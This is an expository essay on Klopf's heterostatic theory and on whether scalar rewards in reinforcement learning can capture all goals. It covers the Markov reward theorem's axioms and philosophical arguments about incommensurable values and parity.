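# Heterostatic reward maximisation and the commensurability of scalar rewards

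## What a heterostatic agent is and what it must assume

A heterostat is a system whose primary goal is to maximise some variable. Klopf introduced the term in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), a technical report for the US Air Force. He was looking for one principle that would explain how nerve cells, brains and societies adapt, and that engineers could build into machines. His variable was, roughly, pleasure minus pain. An animal or machine of this kind usually has several goals, such as food, water and safety, which change as it ages or as its surroundings change. It can maximise a single quantity only if everything it pursues counts towards that quantity at some definite rate. The problem of commensurability is whether goods as different as a meal and an hour of safety have a common measure, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about it.

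### Steady states and maxima

Klopf contrasted his idea with homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal condition. He traced the concept to the physiologist Claude Bernard in 1859 and the word to Walter Cannon in 1929. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby later generalised the idea to cover machines. Ashby defined "essential variables" as those, such as body temperature, that are closely linked to survival and to one another. A system is in homeostasis when these variables hold steady at values that let it keep functioning, and a homeostat is a system that uses feedback to reach or maintain that condition. By 1960 Ashby argued that homeostasis was the goal of much normal adult human behaviour, and perhaps all of it.

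Klopf argued instead that animals seek a maximal condition. They keep their essential variables steady because they cannot get far towards the maximum otherwise, since an animal that freezes or starves loses its pleasures too. Homeostasis is therefore necessary but not sufficient for heterostasis, which would explain why animals spend so much time and energy on what is only a subgoal. Klopf also proposed a mechanism in which the limbic system and hypothalamus send excitation to the brain's control centre when its decisions lead towards homeostasis, and inhibition when they lead away. A steady temperature then matters to the animal because of what it adds to the quantity being maximised.

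The maximum also differs from a set point because the highest value the variable can take changes with what the environment allows. Even an animal that stayed at its maximum all day would therefore not be in a steady state. Klopf thought that living systems rarely or never reach the maximum in practice, so he defined a heterostat as a system that moves towards a maximum, whether or not it gets there. A system that pursues both kinds of goal is named after its primary one. Klopf used "seek" to mean converging on a state through feedback, which a single cell can do and which doesn't require foresight.

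An animal therefore need not have survival as its goal. Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, an assessment of the theory, explain this more clearly than Klopf did. An animal may act directly to get more of certain sensations, and natural selection has determined which ones, since ancestors that pursued the wrong sensations left fewer descendants. Survival and reproduction are then side effects of the animal's goal-seeking, though selection makes them hardly accidental.

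Barto and Sutton also explained why the contrast with Ashby matters for behaviour. Ashby's machine, the Homeostat, tries a new setting of its controls whenever a critical variable is outside its limits. Once all the variables are back within limits, it stops. A heterostat has no such stopping signal. It faces what engineers call an extremum search, in which the searcher cannot tell from any reading that it has found the best value available. A homeostat can also be described as minimising its distance from a set point, but its designer knows in advance that the minimum is zero.

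Some later work on artificial curiosity uses "heterostatic" in a different sense. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, follow an earlier classification that calls a motivation homeostatic if the agent can satiate it and heterostatic if it pushes the agent out of its habitual states. Their learning agent is also a heterostat in Klopf's sense, since it maximises an expected sum of rewards, but the two meanings are independent. The rest of this report uses Klopf's meaning.

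### Pleasure minus pain

Klopf began with an analogy that he admitted was less than rigorous. Neurons stand to brains roughly as people stand to societies. People, if Aristotle was right, aim at happiness in everything they do. Perhaps, then, neurons are hedonists too. To give this a physical meaning he turned to the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Excitatory signals push the voltage up from its resting level (depolarisation) and make the cell more likely to fire, while inhibitory signals push it down (hyperpolarisation) and make firing less likely. He identified depolarisation with pleasure and hyperpolarisation with pain. The heterostatic variable μ, over a stretch of time from *t* to *t* + τ, is

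μ = D − H = ∫ [v(s) − v₀] ds, with s running from t to t + τ,

where v is the membrane voltage, v₀ its resting value, D the total depolarisation over the period and H the total hyperpolarisation.

The formula rests on two assumptions about measurement. It subtracts pain from pleasure, which makes sense only if both come in the same unit, and it adds up moments, which makes sense only if a unit of pleasure now equals a unit slightly later. A deep, short dip in voltage therefore exactly cancels a long, shallow rise of the same area. Both assumptions seem minor for a single cell, because membrane voltage is one physical quantity.

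In a second version of the variable, the neuron maximises the average of the excitation it receives minus the inhibition. Klopf observed that, so far as excitation and inhibition vary independently, maximising the difference amounts to maximising excitation and minimising inhibition. In that case the neuron could pursue the two aims separately and behave in the same way, without a common scale. The scale matters when excitation and inhibition rise together. If firing in some situation brings five extra units of excitation and three of inhibition, the two aims conflict, and only the subtraction determines that the neuron should fire.

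The neuron raises μ by altering its synapses, the connections through which signals reach it. When the cell fires, every synapse that was active just beforehand becomes eligible for change. If depolarisation follows shortly afterwards, the eligible excitatory synapses grow stronger, and the cell becomes more likely to fire when the same inputs return. If hyperpolarisation follows, the eligible inhibitory synapses grow stronger, and the cell becomes less likely to fire. Klopf excluded a trivial way of raising μ, in which the cell simply turns its excitatory synapses up and its inhibitory ones off. Drawing on studies of Pavlovian conditioning, he supposed that feedback works best about 400 milliseconds after firing and has no effect after a few seconds. The net effect of mixed feedback depends on how much of each kind arrives and when. A synapse changes roughly in proportion to the size of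 the polarisation, so the rule requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, not just a ranking.

The experimental support was mixed. Klopf cited 1964 work on rat cortex in which Bindman, Lippold and Redfearn passed a weak depolarising current through an electrode for five to ten minutes, after which neurons near the tip fired faster for up to five hours. Reversing the current had the opposite effect, and both results fit the rule. But in conditioning experiments on nearly 250 rat neurons, Bureš and Burešová found that about half of the cells that changed did so in the opposite direction to the rule's prediction, as though depolarisation were the punishment. Klopf suggested either a second type of neuron or an artefact of the artificial current, and went ahead with one type. None of these experiments tested whether a whole animal maximises anything.

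Klopf nevertheless applied the subtraction to the whole animal. In his theory, how intensely an animal feels pleasure or pain depends on the number of depolarising neurons minus the number of hyperpolarising ones in its control centre, which he placed in the reticular formation of the midbrain and thalamus. The kind of experience it has, whether joy, grief or the taste of something, depends on which neurons are in which state, and specifying that takes a vector of about a billion entries. The theory therefore allows pleasures to differ in kind, but only their degree, a single number, drives behaviour.

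Klopf called pleasure and pain the "two fundamental currencies" of the nervous system, and subtracting one from the other fixes their exchange rate at one to one. His best illustration is the soldier who has a severe wound but feels no pain. On his account, the wound causes a lot of inhibition, but the fight causes more excitation, so the balance stays positive until the fighting ends. The example is suggestive, but a nervous system that blocked pain signals during a fight would produce the same behaviour without weighing pleasure against pain.

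### From neurons to nations

Klopf thought it plausible that if every element of a system seeks the same kind of goal, the system as a whole seeks it too. On this view, brains are heterostats because neurons are, and he extended the list of heterostats to families, neighbourhoods, cities, regions and nations. The variable a society maximises is the total pleasure of its members, with pain counted as negative. This requires a much stronger assumption than the neuron case. Membrane voltage gives a single cell a common unit for excitation and inhibition, but the theory supplies no unit for adding one person's pleasure to another's.

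Klopf qualified the claim by distinguishing two kinds of heterostat. In an *integrated* heterostat, the whole reaches its maximum whenever every part reaches its own, and he wondered whether this might be the condition for a perfect democracy. In a *limited* heterostat, one controlling part maximises its own variable and constrains the rest, as in a dictatorship. He thought the brain was of the limited kind, since its control centre pursues its own excitation and not that of all the brain's neurons. This weakens the original claim considerably, because a limited heterostat maximises something only in the sense that its controlling part does. Barto and Sutton were more cautious about collections of goal-seekers. They expected such collections to raise the problems of game theory, such as coalitions, side payments and threats, in which it is often unclear what "optimal" means for the group.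 Theorems about collective choice can test whether wholes inherit a single goal from their parts.

### How the idea reached reinforcement learning

Klopf's neuroscience had less influence than his insistence on maximisation. From 1977 to 1980 the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether his ideas were new and worth pursuing. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that he joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton arrived later as a graduate student. They recognised Klopf's hypothesis as a version of psychology's law of effect that operates locally in each neuron. Under that law, which Edward Thorndike stated in 1911, responses followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and those followed by discomfort become less likely.

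Barto and Sutton were surprised that computer scientists had done so little with such a familiar idea. Many researchers thought they were studying trial and error but were studying error correction, in which a teacher supplies the right answer and the machine reduces its distance from it. In trial-and-error learning, as Barto describes it, the machine receives only an evaluation, usually a single number, from a source he calls a critic. The critic doesn't need to know the right action, or even observe the action taken, as long as it can judge the consequences. In 1981 Barto and Sutton had concluded that learning rules of Klopf's type were very promising and that researchers had barely explored them. Sutton then developed methods for predicting future reward from a learner's own successive predictions, and in 1983 he, Barto and Charles Anderson combined such a predictor with a trial-and-error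 learner that balanced a pole on a moving cart. Modern reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind DeepMind's Go-playing programs, grew in large part out of this work.

In Klopf's neuron, every incoming signal was also a reward or a punishment, and membrane voltage put them all on a common scale. The standard form of reinforcement learning later separated reward from the agent's other information, so a designer or evolution must now construct that scale by determining what number the agent receives as reward.

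Barto and Sutton recognised early that the optimum may be unclear when several measures apply to an agent's inputs. If one real-valued measure ranks the inputs, any input is better than, worse than or equal to any other. If several measures each apply to a different aspect of the input, some pairs may stand in none of these relations. They added that the problem reduces to the simple case if a useful single number exists for each combination of measures. Most of the dispute over scalar reward is about whether such a number exists.

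### Rewards, returns and kinds of scale

In reinforcement learning a *scalar reward* is a single number R that the agent receives at each step. The agent does not try to make each reward as large as possible in isolation. It tries to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives distant rewards nearly full weight. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising a sum of this kind can capture everything we mean by goals, and it is a bold defence of putting all goals on a single scale.

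Economists and decision theorists use a related notion, the *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When the choice is between gambles, the numbers are assigned so that preferred gambles have higher expected values. An agent receives reward at each step, whereas utility is assigned to a whole outcome, so the closest equivalent of utility in reinforcement learning is the return.

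An agent that adds rewards needs them to be on a *cardinal* scale, where the sizes of the differences between numbers matter as well as their order. On an *ordinal* scale only the order matters, so 1, 2, 3 conveys the same information as 1, 2, 100. Temperature scales are cardinal, since switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of a degree but not which of two differences is larger. To see why adding rewards requires a cardinal scale, suppose one course of action has rewards of 2 and 2, and another has rewards of 3 and 0. Without discounting, the first has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the reward of 3 is relabelled as 10 and the others are left alone, the order of the individual rewards stays the same, but the second course now has the higher total, 10 to 4.

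Two goods are *commensurable* if one cardinal scale measures both, so that a given amount of one equals some amount of the other. They are *comparable* if some positive relation of value holds between them, such as better, worse or equally good. Commensurable goods are always comparable, but comparable goods may lack a common scale. A person may be sure that a particular novel is better than a particular symphony without supposing that the novel is worth some number of symphonies. Some philosophers call goods "incommensurable" when they merely lack a common unit. Others reserve the word for goods that are neither equal nor better or worse than each other, which is close to what "incomparable" means here. Arguments that seem to contradict each other sometimes differ only in how they use these words.

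### A forager with two needs

Suppose a desert animal uses up food and water every hour. Before dark it can reach either a patch of seeds, which would give it three portions of food, or a spring, which would give it two portions of water. To choose as a maximiser, it needs one scale for comparing its different goals and one scale for comparing rewards at different times, and the quantity it maximises must have a maximum.

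The scale across goals is an exchange rate. If a portion of food is worth 1 and a portion of water is worth *w*, the seeds are worth 3 and the spring is worth 2*w*, so the forager should go east if *w* is below 1.5 and west if it is above. The forager can't tell which way to go if it knows only that more food is better than less and more water is better than less. Knowing that a portion of water is worth more than a portion of food isn't enough either, because that is true both at *w* = 1.2, where it should go east, and at *w* = 2, where it should go west.

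A scale across times must first account for delay. Suppose a puddle offers one portion of water now, and a spring some hours away offers two. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the forager should walk to the spring if it is six hours away (2 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.06) but drink from the puddle if it is seven (2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96). The forager's goals also change, which is harder to handle than delay. Suppose *w* is 1 in the wet season and 2 in the dry season. These values settle every choice between food and water within either season, but not how much the forager should give up in the wet season to be better off in the dry one. If all its dry-season rewards were multiplied by ten, its choices within the dry season would stay the same, but it should make much larger sacrifices beforehand. The forager therefore also needs a scale that holds across times, which no exchange rate between food and water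 provides.

It seems safe to assume that a maximum exists when a forager has two places to go and one evening to spend, but less safe over a long life. If the forager lives for ever and does not discount, one portion a day and two portions a day both add up to infinity, so comparing the sums no longer shows that two is better. A discount factor of 0.9 per day restores the difference, with returns of 10 and 20. But discounting does not always ensure that a maximum exists. Suppose a fruit doubles in value each day it stays on the branch. At the same discount factor, each extra day of waiting multiplies its present value by 1.8, so it is always better to wait, and a forager that always waits starves. Klopf's definition does not prevent this, because it asks only that a heterostat move towards a maximum, and each postponement improves on the previous plan.

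## The case that one number is enough

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004 and meant it to cover "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If he is right, the forager can always weigh food against water, because some assignment of numbers to its experiences captures whatever it is trying to do.

### One reward and many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, defended a related thesis in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep its hunger down in a real forest, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, control its limbs, plan where to store food, remember where it put it, and bluff so that rivals don't steal it. It needs no separate goal for memory or bluffing, since both help keep it fed.

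Silver and colleagues also think that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion, and might even start a company to collect them. Their evidence comes from games. AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier move. It mastered openings, tactics and endgames together, though earlier researchers had treated these as separate problems with separate objectives.

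This is evidence about abilities, and the squirrel is assumed to have only one goal. Silver and colleagues distinguish the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal, from their own thesis, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one reward. Their thesis could be true even if food and water had no common scale, because pursuing either might be enough to make a squirrel clever.

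*Reward is enough* argues that a scalar signal can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. Where nobody can write the objective down, a person can supply the number by judging results, which allows for "I'll know it when I see it" goals. The paper treats learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, with the expectation that a solution to the general problem will solve the special cases too. For a forager that needs food and water, the reward would then be its portions of food plus *w* times its portions of water. That is correct, but it assumes a value for *w*, and the dispute is over whether the forager must have a definite exchange rate between food and water at all.

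### Goals as rankings of histories

A much stronger argument starts without any numbers. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked what goals must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. In their model, the agent makes an observation and takes an action at each step. They call each such pair a *transition*, and a sequence of transitions a *history*. In one history, the forager might see a hawk and hide, see seeds and eat, then see nothing and sleep. Since chance affects what happens, choosing a plan means choosing a gamble (a probability distribution over histories).

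In this model, a goal is a ranking of such gambles. The ranking is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits which histories the agent can bring about. The ranking may belong to the agent or to a designer who wants the agent to do something. If it belongs to a designer, the histories consist of what the designer observes.

The agent compares *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, by the histories they lead to. It prefers policy A to policy B if, from some step onwards, it always prefers the gamble on histories that A has produced so far to the one that B has produced. Two policies with identical histories therefore count as equally good, even if they would choose different actions in a place the agent never visits.

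Bowling and colleagues also interpret "cumulative sum" broadly, letting the discount factor γ(t) vary with the transition *t*. A value of 1 everywhere covers undiscounted totals and long-run averages, a constant below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, and a value of 0 marks the end of an episode.

### The axioms

Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s. *Completeness* requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. The forager must therefore be able to rank three portions of food against two portions of water, even if it ranks them equally.

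*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If the forager likes the seeds at least as much as the spring, and the spring at least as much as an evening in its burrow, it must like the seeds at least as much as the evening in its burrow.

Suppose next that the forager prefers the seeds to the spring, but a hawk is nearby. Whichever it sets out for, there is a three in ten chance that it will spend the evening hiding under the same bush. *Independence* requires that it still prefer to set out for the seeds, because the hawk affects both trips equally. The same must hold for any other probability short of certainty.

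Independence met with scepticism when von Neumann and Morgenstern's results were new. Bowling and colleagues support it by pointing out that it implies a weaker principle, which they find much harder to reject: what an agent wants now should not depend on earlier events that could have happened but didn't. This argument is useful against rival theories that violate the weaker principle, as some theories of constrained goals do. But it doesn't establish independence, since someone can accept the weaker principle and still reject independence.

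*Continuity* does the most to create a common scale. If the forager ranks the seeds first, the spring second and capture by the hawk last, continuity requires a break-even probability at which it is indifferent between a safe trip to the spring and a gamble between the seeds and capture. If it breaks even at a 99% chance of the seeds and a 1% chance of capture, the spring lies 99% of the way up from capture to the seeds. The forager's choices alone therefore place water on the same scale as food and danger. A forager that refused any risk of capture, however small, in exchange for a better meal would violate the axiom.

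Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these four axioms exactly when some utility function *u* represents its preferences over gambles. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, but the agent may need to remember its entire past to compute it. Bowling and colleagues needed another axiom to get a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

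Bowling and colleagues' axiom of *temporal γ-indifference* concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Let *t* be an hour's walk, A an evening at the seeds and B an evening at the spring. The axiom requires that the forager prefer "walk, then A" to "walk, then B" by γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. "How much" is defined entirely through choices, without presupposing a scale. A beats B by as much as C beats D exactly when the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss over A and D and a fair coin toss over B and C. Uneven odds express multiples such as γ(t).

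The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) is 1. A fair coin decides whether the forager gets a good evening or a poor one, and the forager must choose which of the two would come after an hour's walk. It has no preference, because it has an even chance of the walk either way and doesn't value an evening less for being delayed.

An animal with bodily needs can easily break this rule. Suppose the forager prefers food to water, but after an hour of eating salty seeds it prefers water to food. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference.

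*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) had already studied goals that no Markov reward can express, and one of its counterexamples can be adapted to the desert. The forager alternates between two sites and can eat or drink at each. It wants to eat at one and drink at the other, and doesn't mind which is which. A Markov reward assigns one number to eating and one to drinking at each site. The two mixed plans therefore have the same combined reward as "always eat" and "always drink", so they cannot both earn more than each of the others. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference, because the value of eating at one site depends on what the forager did at the other.

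They also describe a repair, which is to let the agent or its designer observe more. If the forager's observations include its thirst, then "drinks while thirsty" and "drinks while not thirsty" are different transitions and can have different rewards. Including a record of what it did at the last site solves the problem of the mixed plans in the same way. The reward stays scalar, but more situations need a number.

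### From choices to a reward function

The Markov reward theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u*, a reward function *r* and a discount function γ such that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected *u*, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t·h is the history that begins with the transition *t* and continues with *h*. Its value is the reward for *t* plus the discounted value of *h*. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the sum of discounted rewards that reinforcement learning maximises.

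The main step of the proof starts with the utility function *u* from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Setting the utility of the empty history to 0 fixes *u* except for its unit. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of *t* alone. Applying temporal γ-indifference to *h* and the empty history then gives the equation. Conversely, any reward of this form produces preferences that satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

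A few choices are enough to build a reward function for a forager whose days each bring either food or water. Suppose it chooses between a day with food for certain and a gamble that gives either a day with water or nothing (the empty history). If it is indifferent when the chance of water is one half, a day with food is worth half as much as a day with water, so we can give food a reward of 1 and water a reward of 2.

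Finding the discount factor takes one more choice for each kind of day. The forager chooses between one day with water for certain and a gamble that gives either two such days or nothing. If it is indifferent when the chance of two days is two thirds, then two days with water are worth 3. The first contributes 2, so the second adds 1, and the discount factor after a day with water is ½. If it is also indifferent at two thirds when the days bring food, then two days with food are worth 1.5, and the discount factor is again ½. This discount is steep, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

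These three answers fix the value of every longer history:

| History | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 2 | 2 |
| Food, then water | 1 + ½ × 2 | 2 |
| Water, then food | 2 + ½ × 1 | 2.5 |
| Food, then water, then food | 1 + ½ × 2.5 | 2.25 |

The forager should therefore prefer to drink first and eat second. It should also be indifferent between a day with water and a day with food followed by a day with water. If it isn't, its preferences violate at least one axiom.

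Bowling and colleagues give a general algorithm for this. It sorts all one-step histories together with those that take the same step twice, then narrows down the odds to find each history's break-even point between the best and the worst. It then calculates each discount factor as u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, which for the forager's water is 3/2 − 1, or ½.

### Which axiom fails?

The axioms include no common unit for food and water, but a forager that satisfies them values a day with water exactly twice as much as a day with food, and changing the unit of reward does not change that ratio. Commensurability is therefore a conclusion of the argument, not a premise. Anyone who denies that two goods share a scale must say which axiom fails or deny that goals are rankings of histories. Someone who thinks that some goods cannot be ranked against each other will reject completeness, and someone who gives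 safety absolute priority over food will reject continuity. Constrained goals and some attitudes to risk conflict with independence, and goals that depend on the past conflict with temporal γ-indifference unless the agent keeps a record of the past.

David Abel, who co-authored the theorem, points out with Ho and Harutyunyan in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms. A designer who thinks that happiness and justice may be incomparable cannot encode that view in a reward function, because the completeness axiom rules it out. The paper recommends that researchers ask whether the axioms suit the goal in hand, but it doesn't argue that these values really are incomparable.

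The theorem also doesn't determine what the exchange rates should be. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designers' preferences satisfy the axioms, one number captures them. But if the designers don't know how much delay would justify a slightly greater risk of a crash, the theorem can't supply the answer, and the algorithm would need it from them as input. The weighted mix that Silver and colleagues describe doesn't supply the exchange rates either, though anyone whose trade-offs are already consistent can use it.

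The theorem also reverses the order of explanation in Klopf's theory, where the quantity is a voltage in the neuron and behaviour results from it. The theorem starts with preferences and derives a number that summarises them. An agent could satisfy every axiom without having anything in its brain or program that corresponds to the number.

Even a complete ranking of gambles over histories can leave some policies unranked. Suppose the forager doesn't discount future rewards, and one policy brings total rewards of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and so on by the end of each day, while another brings 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and so on. The first is always ahead on odd days and the second on even days. Since neither ever takes a permanent lead, the forager prefers neither policy, but it isn't indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues' method for handling endless histories produces this gap, and they note that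 other researchers have proposed alternatives.

Another objection is that the axioms don't describe people. Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, among others, showed that human choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, and that their theorem applies to goals that people can express rationally. This answers evidence of mistakes well, since a hiker who misjudges the chance of rain and gets soaked may still have consistent preferences about getting wet. It is less convincing when people understand that a choice violates an axiom and stand by it, because then the goal itself seems to violate the axiom. The reply also makes it harder for defenders of the scalar view to cite orderly behaviour as evidence for a common scale, since it treats disorderly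 behaviour as poor evidence against one.

### Reward as a notation for preferences

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) interprets the theorem by comparing goals with sentences. A sentence has a form, its syntax, and a meaning, its semantics. Abel and Ho regard rewards as syntax and the agent's preferences over policies as what the rewards mean. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, so two utility functions that assign different numbers to the same events mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences.

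On this reading, Bowling and colleagues worked out what one language can express, given one way of connecting rewards to preferences. Abel and Ho call their rule for comparing policies natural, but "just one choice", and expect researchers to explore others. They list several languages that can express more than Markov reward, including one with explicit constraints and one that ranks objectives in strict priority. They suggest that much of Markov reward's popularity comes from its convenience. It allows dynamic programming, which efficiently calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it.

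The forager's break-even point between food and water is a fact about its preferences and stays the same however anyone rescales the numbers, so the common scale is more than notation. How much of the reward function has this kind of meaning depends on which preferences it has to represent. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who is training for a marathon and adds a small reward for beating the previous day's time. Without a matching penalty for slipping back, the runner earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. With the right penalty, the best training plan is the same as it was before the extra rewards, although the reward for almost every day has changed. The theorem still fixes everything about the rewards except their unit, because Bowling and colleagues require the numbers to represent the agent's preferences over every finite history, including a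 single day. If the numbers only have to pick out the best long-run plan, many different sets of daily rewards will work equally well, and the reward for one day no longer shows what that day is worth.

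## The case that some goods share no common scale

Most philosophers who doubt that there is a common scale reject completeness, one of the axioms from which Bowling and colleagues derived it. These philosophers think that sometimes neither of two options is better, the two aren't equally good, and no further information would change this.

An older doubt concerns only whether all goods share a unit of measurement. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) traces this doubt to Aristotle, who thought some goods were too different for money to measure, though he hinted that a stipulated currency might work for practical purposes. Goods without a shared unit can still be comparable. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang notes that donating a bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a car.

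Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes it difficult to accept all the comparisons, including those between gambles, while denying that the goods share a unit. Anyone who does so must reject one of the theorem's other axioms or argue that numbers derived from choices between gambles don't measure how good things are.

### Two careers and a small improvement

In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the argument that he and others built on such cases. It has three premises:

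1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

It follows that the original careers aren't equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid law career would be better than the music career, which contradicts premise 3. Likewise, if two weights balance exactly, adding a gram to either side tips the scales.

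If the forager has no preference between three portions of food and two of water, and a portion of food is worth 1, then a portion of water must be worth exactly 1.5. Adding a tenth of a portion of food makes the food worth 3.1 and the water 3, so the forager should now prefer the food. If it still has no preference, no exchange rate between food and water fits its choices.

In decision theory, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument for preferences in 1958, long before Raz, and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject the conclusion, but in *The case for comparability* they prove the argument valid and attack its premises instead. The disagreement is about whether anyone can be entitled to accept premises 1 and 3 together and, if so, what relation holds between the careers.

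### Mere ignorance

The person may be unable to tell that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a case in which such ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of one drink may fade before you try the other, which he said had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang therefore offers another case, in which you compare two dresses that are both in view at once.

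Careers are harder, since nobody has that kind of authority over which life would go better. Chang has another argument for such cases that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. It compares two very different careers while varying the pay of one a dollar at a time. That career is better than the other at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between it is neither. The two can't be equal at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make the career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one after all.

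Someone who believes in a hidden exact ranking can consistently say that at some salary an extra dollar makes one career better than the other, though nobody can know what that salary is. But they have to explain why people who have studied two options carefully so often conclude that neither is better, rather than that they don't know which is better. The tea case is more useful for a theory of agents, because an agent's preferences are closer to its tastes than to the objective merits of careers.

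### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. He also thought that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. Many people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, part of being a companion to someone is believing that companionship and money can't be ranked against each other. He didn't mean that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The indignation is also weak evidence about value, since people may have good reason to refuse to put a price on something even if its value can be compared with that of money.

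Regret is even weaker evidence. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate while clearly preferring the vanilla. James Griffin uses "irreplaceability" to mean that a gain of one kind doesn't restore a loss of another, and he warns against mistaking it for incomparability.

Chang accepts that some options are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*. In her example, Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, but neither is more creative than the other. She imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then assumes that a small change in a single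 respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Working back up the line one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, and so that some relation other than the familiar three must hold between them.

This *chaining argument* at least refutes the idea that a difference in kind is enough to prevent comparison. Music and sculpture are as different in Talentlessi's case as in Michelangelo's. But Chang admits that its main assumption has exceptions. Suppose we can't compare one person's well-being with another's, and we call one state of affairs better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If the first number is your well-being and the second is mine, then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. Raising your well-being by one in the second state gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). This small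 change makes the states comparable, and undoing it makes them incomparable again. Chang therefore restricts the assumption to goods that we can trade off against each other. This weakens the argument considerably, since anyone who thinks two goods are incomparable is likely to doubt that we can always trade them off.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sees a more basic flaw, which is that the argument is a *sorites*, a fallacy that depends on a vague term such as "rich". Someone with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds isn't rich. Chang anticipated the charge and argued that hard cases aren't borderline cases of "better". Elson grants that for the sake of argument, but suggests that the line between the sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who aren't may be blurred. Michelangelo could then be definitely incomparable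 with Mozart, and Talentlessi definitely comparable, though no single step between them seems to make the difference.

If the line is sharp, however, Chang's assumption amounts to denying that any such line exists, and a believer in incomparability has no reason to grant that. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and comparability*, also suspects that the assumption begs the question. Boot rejects the assumption outright and takes the small-improvement argument to support Raz after all. These objections don't rule out parity, but they remove its main support.

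### Imprecise or vague?

Derek Parfit made the argument with a literary example. A poet and a novelist are competing for a prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but it needn't follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. Parfit concluded that comparisons between such different achievements are inherently rough. Two poets may be comparable fairly precisely, but a poet and a novelist only within a range. He insisted that this imprecision didn't come from vague words and would remain even if we knew all the facts. Griffin also wrote of options that are "roughly equal".

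John Broome thinks vagueness fully explains such cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even when we know exactly how many hairs they have. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one. This explanation doesn't require a new relation between values, because most words are already vague.

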